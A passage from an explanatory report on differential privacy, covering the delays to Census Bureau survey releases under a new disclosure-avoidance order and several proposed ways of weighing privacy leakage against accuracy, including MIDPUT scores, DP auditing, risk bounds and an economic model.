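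The first product harmed was the American Community Survey (ACS), which asks a sample of households every year about income, housing, health insurance and dozens of other subjects. According to CTData's *Differential Privacy*, Abowd, who has since left the bureau, listed all of the survey's tables and its public sample of individual records among the products affected.

On August 2, 2026, bureau leaders took questions about the order at a statistics conference in Boston. They said they were not discontinuing any products (Hart, *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, 2026). They also conceded that the ban would limit what they could publish (Talking Points Memo, *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*, 2026). Both statements can be true, since the bureau could keep a product but publish fewer tables in it.

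Two days later, the Census Bureau announced that it had no date for the 2025 one-year estimates because it was looking for methods that complied with the order, though it still hoped to publish them in 2026. On September 4, The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, wrote to the commerce secretary about what it called an indefinite delay. By October 13 the bureau had set a date for the one-year tables, although Census State Data Centers (2026) noted that it had none for the remaining products. The tables came out on October 29, the first ACS release under the new policy, according to CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026).

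The table compares these dates with the previous year's, which come from a Census Bureau presentation.

| Product | 2024 data | 2025 data |
|---|---|---|
| One-year estimates | September 11, 2025 | October 29, 2026 |
| One-year supplemental estimates | December 4, 2025 | October 29, 2026 |
| One-year individual records | December 4, 2025 | No date as of October 13, 2026 |
| Five-year estimates | January 29, 2026 | Planned for January 2027 |

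The main ACS tables were seven weeks late, and the supplemental ones came out five weeks early. On December 4, 2026, the Census Bureau announced that it planned to release the five-year estimates in January, about the same time as the year before but later than the usual December. So far, the order has delayed the ACS less than its critics feared in the summer.

Loss of detail is the more serious risk. The October release was an easy test of it, because the Census Bureau publishes one-year estimates only for areas with at least 65,000 people, and supplemental estimates for those with at least 20,000. Smaller places appear only in the five-year estimates, which combine answers from 2021 to 2025. In Jarosz's *ACS Data Delay* (2026), a thread on a data users' forum, another user asked in September whether future releases would have fewer tables and less local detail. Mark Mather of the Population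 Reference Bureau replied that some loss of detail seemed unavoidable and would probably be greatest for small areas and groups.

The full effect may not be visible even in January, because the bureau plans to convert the ACS gradually and finish by 2029. Before the order took effect, the bureau had already published data for four of the five years covered by the next estimates, so it may be able to use files that already contain noise.

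### Plans for 2030

The 2030 census will be a much harder test, because it tries to count everyone and publishes data for every block. An attacker usually cannot tell whether a particular person was in the ACS sample, whereas nearly everyone is in a census. The bureau calls census data the hardest to protect. It plans to publish trial tables in mid-2027 so that users can comment before it chooses a method.

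CTData (2026) lists separate proposals to remove the questions on race and ethnicity, change the rules on where people count as resident, and exclude some non-citizens from the totals that determine each state's seats in Congress. The public had until November 2 to comment. Without race and ethnicity, the block tables would reveal far less about each person, and the 2010 attack would lose most of its purpose. But states and courts could no longer use the tables to check whether a new map divides minority voters, which is one of the main reasons they need block data.

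## Attempts to measure leakage and cost on one scale

The census dispute was partly about how much error in a block count is worth accepting to protect a resident, and there was no accepted scale for comparing the two. Researchers have proposed several. The simplest subtracts the loss in accuracy from the gain in privacy, and the most ambitious assigns both a monetary value.

### A single score

Forough and Haddadi, who designed DynaNoise, also proposed a score called MIDPUT for comparing defences against membership inference:

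MIDPUT = (1/n) × Σ Δ_A − Δ_acc.

Here n is the number of attacks tested, Δ_A is how much the defence lowers attack A's success rate, and Δ_acc is how much the defence lowers the model's accuracy. Higher scores are better.

Suppose an undefended model is right 80% of the time, an attack on its confidence scores succeeds 70% of the time, and a label-only attack succeeds 65% of the time. The table compares two hypothetical defences. Defence A disguises the confidence scores, as MemGuard does, and defence B reduces overfitting.

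| | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 80% | 76% |
| Success of the attack on scores | 50% | 58% |
| Success of the label-only attack | 65% | 53% |
| MIDPUT, attack on scores | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| MIDPUT, label-only attack | 0 | 0.08 |
| MIDPUT, both attacks | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Defence A ranks first on the attack on scores and on the average, but B ranks first on the label-only attack. Adding a second label-only attack with the same results would lower A's average to 0.07 and leave B's at 0.08, which would put B first overall.

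The published rankings are just as sensitive. On CIFAR-10, DynaNoise has the highest score averaged over six attacks, 0.104, ahead of SELENA's 0.073. Against the likelihood-ratio attack alone, SELENA leads with 0.073 to DynaNoise's 0.069. All six attacks rely on confidence scores, so the average favours defences that disguise those scores. HAMP held all six to exactly 50% on CIFAR-10, yet Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* that the label-only attack from the canary tests still defeats it.

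MIDPUT also depends on how much the undefended model leaked. DynaNoise lowered the attacks' average success rate from 62% to 51% on CIFAR-10's photographs, and from 54% to 50% on SST-2's sentences. Its MIDPUT score was 0.104 on the photographs and only 0.041 on the sentences, although attackers ended up slightly closer to random guessing there.

The formula gives a percentage point of accuracy the same weight as a percentage point of attack success, whether the model sorts photographs or diagnoses cancer. It also leaves out computing time. Forough and Haddadi describe the overall score as a summary and advise readers to judge security mainly from the results for each attack.

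### Accuracy at a given epsilon

Differential privacy researchers usually plot accuracy against ε. One of the CIFAR-10 networks that Modi and colleagues trained, for example, was 52.5% accurate at ε = 2, 61.8% at ε = 4 and 71.4% at ε = 10. A method whose curve lies above this one gives more accuracy for the same guarantee, as long as both use the same dataset, the same δ and the same unit of protection. MemGuard, HAMP and encryption have no ε, so they cannot be plotted this way.

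A proven ε may also be much higher than the leakage any real attacker could achieve, partly because the proof for DP-SGD assumes an attacker who sees every training step, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) points out.

Privacy auditing approaches ε from below. Differential privacy limits an attack's true-positive rate (TPR) for any given false-positive rate (FPR), so an attack that achieves certain rates proves that ε is at least

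ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

*UniAud* (2025) gives a simpler version that leaves out δ. Auditors measure the rates with canaries, as in the tests by Aerni and colleagues.

Suppose an attack reports a canary in 100 of 200 models trained with it and in 10 of 200 trained without it. The rates are 50% and 5%, so ε appears to be at least ln(10), or 2.3. Allowing for chance, with a 95% confidence limit on each rate, reduces this lower bound to 1.7. A lower bound above the ε a developer claims is evidence that the claim is false, as *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) explains. Audits can therefore reveal programming errors. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) tests for one in which the software adds enough noise for only half of the clipping limit it actually uses.

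### How close audits come to the proof

According to Modi and colleagues, earlier audits of DP-SGD came within about 30% of the proven ε under several assumptions about the attacker, including some where the attacker sees only the finished model. Auditing also now takes less computation. The method in *Let's Ask Gauss* needs a single training run with many canaries, and it recovered 63–84% of the theoretical ε when the auditor could see inside the training process. It got tighter results from 100 canaries than competing methods did from almost 2,500.

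The gap was much wider when Modi and colleagues planted single images and attacked only the finished model. The table shows their estimates for models with a proven ε of 10. The "filter" columns show results for DP-SGD combined with the group's own defence.

| Planted image | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with filter | MNIST digits | MNIST with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered to fool the model | 1.14 | 0.07 | 3.03 | 0 |
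| Wrong label | 0.47 | 0 | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| Unlike the other images in a direction where they vary least | 2.93 | 0 | 3.46 | 0 |

After each pass through the data, the filter permanently removes the five images in each class whose gradients contain the largest values. Over 100 passes, it removed a tenth of CIFAR-10's training images. Filtering lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in these tests. The proven ε stayed at 10, because each image's score depends only on that image and on a model that is already private.

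Two models can thus have the same proven ε and very different audit results. Modi and colleagues accept that either the filter reduces leakage or existing audits miss some of it. Since the filter removes unusual records and auditors plant unusual records, a result near zero is weak evidence about the leakage of sensitive records ordinary enough to pass the filter. The filter may also discard genuine rare cases, though they found only mild harm to minority groups that were large enough.

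The number of models limits how high a lower bound on ε an audit can prove. With 200 models of each kind, even a perfect attack would prove only that ε is at least 4.2. Modi and colleagues, like earlier auditors, therefore extrapolated from the measured error rates by assuming that the noise follows a bell curve. They warn that such shortcuts can overstate the lower bound.

In principle, audits could put all defences against membership inference on one scale, including those with no proven ε. Applying the simple formula to the canary tests by Aerni and colleagues gives an ε of at least 5.7 for HAMP and at least 3.3 for low-noise DP-SGD at about the same accuracy, whereas the proven ε of the DP-SGD model was about 3,600. The undefended model's ε has no upper limit, but the formula gives only 6.9 because the attack found every canary and the test could not measure false-positive rates much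 below 0.1%. The scale therefore understates the difference between a weak defence and none.

### Noise set from a target risk

A hospital may find it easier to decide how much an attacker should be able to learn than to choose an ε. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, start from that decision and work back to the noise. They prove that

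attack success ≤ 1 − f(baseline).

In f-differential privacy, the function f gives the lowest false-negative rate that any membership attack can achieve at a given false-positive rate. The same bound covers singling out a person, inferring an attribute and reconstructing a record. The baseline for comparison is the attacker's chance of success without the model or table.

When the noise follows a bell curve, the bound is the formula used earlier for Google's keyboard models, with the baseline replacing the false-positive rate. The table applies this formula at ρ = 0.5, which is close to the value for the German next-word model.

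| Chance of success without the release | Highest possible chance with it |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.33% |
| 10% | 39% |
| 31% | 69% |
| 50% | 84% |

The largest possible rise is 38 percentage points, from a baseline of 31%. A developer who does not know what attackers already know can limit this worst case.

Kulynych and colleagues tested the method by fine-tuning GPT-2 to tell positive sentences from negative ones. They allowed the chance of reconstructing a record to rise by at most 15 percentage points, whatever the baseline. With an older method of calculating the risk, meeting this limit took so much noise that the model was right only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. The new bound allowed about 20% less noise, and accuracy rose to 70%. The model with less noise leaks more, but the new bound shows that it still meets the limit.

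The method is easiest to abuse through the choice of baseline. Kulynych and colleagues imagine an attacker who wants to know whether someone has HIV. A "marketer" who targets nobody in particular might guess from the share of the population with HIV, while a "journalist" might first look up public information about the person. With the noise in the table, a developer who assumed a baseline of 0.01% could report a risk of 0.33%, even if a well-informed attacker with a baseline of 50% could reach 84%. They warn that this could create "privacy theater". The method also requires a DP guarantee, and it measures only the risk, so the developer still has to judge whether the accuracy is worth that risk.

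### Privacy and usefulness as test errors

Noise means that both attackers and honest analysts have to draw conclusions from uncertain figures. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (de Fondeville, 2026) therefore describes both tasks as hypothesis tests. The attacker tests whether a person's record is in the data, and the analyst tests whether an effect is real.

On the privacy side, de Fondeville, who works at Switzerland's Federal Statistical Office, proposes a measure called relative disclosure risk. It is the largest factor by which a positive test can raise the attacker's belief that someone is in the data:

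R = maximum of TPR/FPR ≤ e^ε.

At ε = 1, R is at most 2.7, so a suspicion of 10% could rise to no more than 27%. With Gaussian noise, R has no upper limit, because the ratio keeps growing as the attacker accepts fewer false positives. De Fondeville therefore calculates R here only for false-positive rates above a chosen minimum, such as 1%.

Usefulness is the power of the analyst's test, meaning its chance of detecting a real effect. In the paper's main example, an analyst tests whether the average of n values between 0 and 1 is above zero. If the true average is m, the power is

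1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − m/s), where s² = σ²/n + 1/(nμ)².

Here α is the analyst's own false-positive rate, σ is the spread of the data, and μ sets the privacy noise, where a smaller μ means more noise. The noise term shrinks faster than the sampling error as n grows, so the noise can hide participants in large studies while adding little error.

De Fondeville calculated the smallest μ that keeps the test's reliability within 1% of its value without noise. The last column below shows how well the best possible membership attack could do at each μ, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

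| People in the study | Smallest μ | Highest possible share of members found |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7.9 | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 0.28 | 2.0% |
| 500 | 0.048 | 1.1% |

With 500 participants, the attacker does hardly better than guessing, but with 15, an analyst who insists on the same reliability gives them practically no protection. An organisation can set the acceptable risk first and use the calculation to check whether the results are still useful, or set the required reliability first and use it to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

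This is the clearest of the proposals for a scientist planning a study, because power is already a standard measure of whether a study is worth running. But the example covers one simple test, while most real projects run many, and it assumes an attacker who knows every record except the target's. Both sides of the trade-off are now error rates, but they describe different harms. Missing the benefit of a drug and exposing a patient's diagnosis may be equally likely but not equally bad. De Fondeville leaves policymakers to judge how bad each one is.

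### Costs and benefits to society

Economists have a standard way to compare different harms, which is to ask how much of one people would accept to avoid the other. Abowd and Schmutte (2018), in *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices*, applied this to official statistics while Abowd was at the Census Bureau. They treat privacy and accuracy as public goods, because everyone gets the same ε and the same published tables. At the best ε,

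accuracy gained from a little more ε = k/b,

where k is the average harm to a person from one more unit of ε, and b is the average benefit to a person from one more unit of accuracy. Below this point, people would gain more from better statistics than they would lose in privacy. Above it, the reverse is true.

Their worked example is a federal programme that funds school districts according to the number of disadvantaged children. If the Census Bureau added Laplace noise to the count for each of 13,000 districts, the total squared error would be 2 × 13,000/ε², and raising ε slightly would reduce it at a rate of 4 × 13,000/ε³. For the harm, Abowd and Schmutte used $1,400 per child for each unit of ε, roughly the average loss to a victim of identity theft. With 46 million children and an average squared spending per pupil of 20 million, the condition becomes

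4 × 13,000/ε³ = 46 million × 1,400/20 million = 3,220.

The best ε is about 2.5, at which a typical district would receive about $2,500 too much or too little, or 70 cents per pupil. At ε = 0.1, a value that privacy advocates might prefer, the typical error would be $63,000, or about $18 per pupil. Giving more weight to accuracy, on the grounds that misallocated money affects the whole population, raises the best ε to 4.74 and lowers the error to $1,334.

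The best ε depends heavily on the $1,400 figure, and nobody knows whether one unit of ε does as much harm as identity theft. If the true figure were $14, the best ε would be almost 12. The example also weighs dollars of harm against squared dollars of misallocated funding, so the result of giving privacy and accuracy "equal" weight depends on the unit of money. Measuring money in thousands of dollars, with the same weights, would change the best ε from 2.5 to 0.25.

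Abowd and Schmutte present the example as an illustration and acknowledge that the data needed are missing. Surveys record people's attitudes to privacy, but it is unclear how these relate to what people would do or pay, and there is "virtually no evidence" on the social value of public statistics. The model still shows what an agency would need to measure to defend its choice of ε on economic grounds.

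### No common unit

Computing time has a market price, so a company can work out what encryption costs it. It can put a price on lost accuracy only for a particular use, and the harm to an exposed person depends on what the data reveal and who learns it. A score that combines the three has to assume how much weight to give each. It also omits any drawback its designers did not think to measure, such as VaultGemma's additional false statements.

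The harm from a defence often falls on people it does not protect. In the warfarin simulation, noise protected the patients whose records had trained the model but increased the risk of stroke for future patients. Adding up both groups' gains and losses could give a favourable total even if the defence was unfair to one group.

Even where researchers use the same measure, their results may not be comparable. HAMP classified 74% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly in Forough and Haddadi's tests and 88% in those by Aerni and colleagues, who used a different network and training method. Attackers did no better than chance in the first study but found more than a quarter of the canaries in the second. Neither result is wrong, but the accuracy from one paper cannot be combined with the leakage from the other because they describe different models.

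### Reporting several numbers

Standards bodies and researchers have recently concentrated on making privacy claims easier to check. In March 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, which advises evaluators to consider ε together with the unit of data it protects, and to look for problems that could undermine the guarantee, such as software errors. These guidelines would help a buyer compare two DP products, but not a DP product with an encrypted one. The 2026 benchmark by Mokhtari and colleagues also covers only differential privacy.

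In *LLM-CEG*, Mivule (2026) finds that auditing tools for language models lack standard measures and proposes a "Privacy Audit Report". The report would list ε and δ, the success of a membership attack, and the model's performance, without combining them. To produce it, a developer sets one threshold for the attack and another for performance, trains the model with DP-SGD, and adjusts ε until the model meets both.

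The evidence for the method is thin. Mivule tried it on a language model with 82 million parameters and a small set of invented medical records. Private training reduced the attacker's advantage over guessing by 71.5%. It also improved the model's perplexity on general text from 180 to about 120, but mainly because the ordinary model had badly overfitted the records. Changing ε from 0.5 to 8 made little difference to the attack, so the test gave little basis for choosing between those values. The procedure also has no rule for stopping when no ε meets both thresholds, so the developer would have to decide which one to relax.
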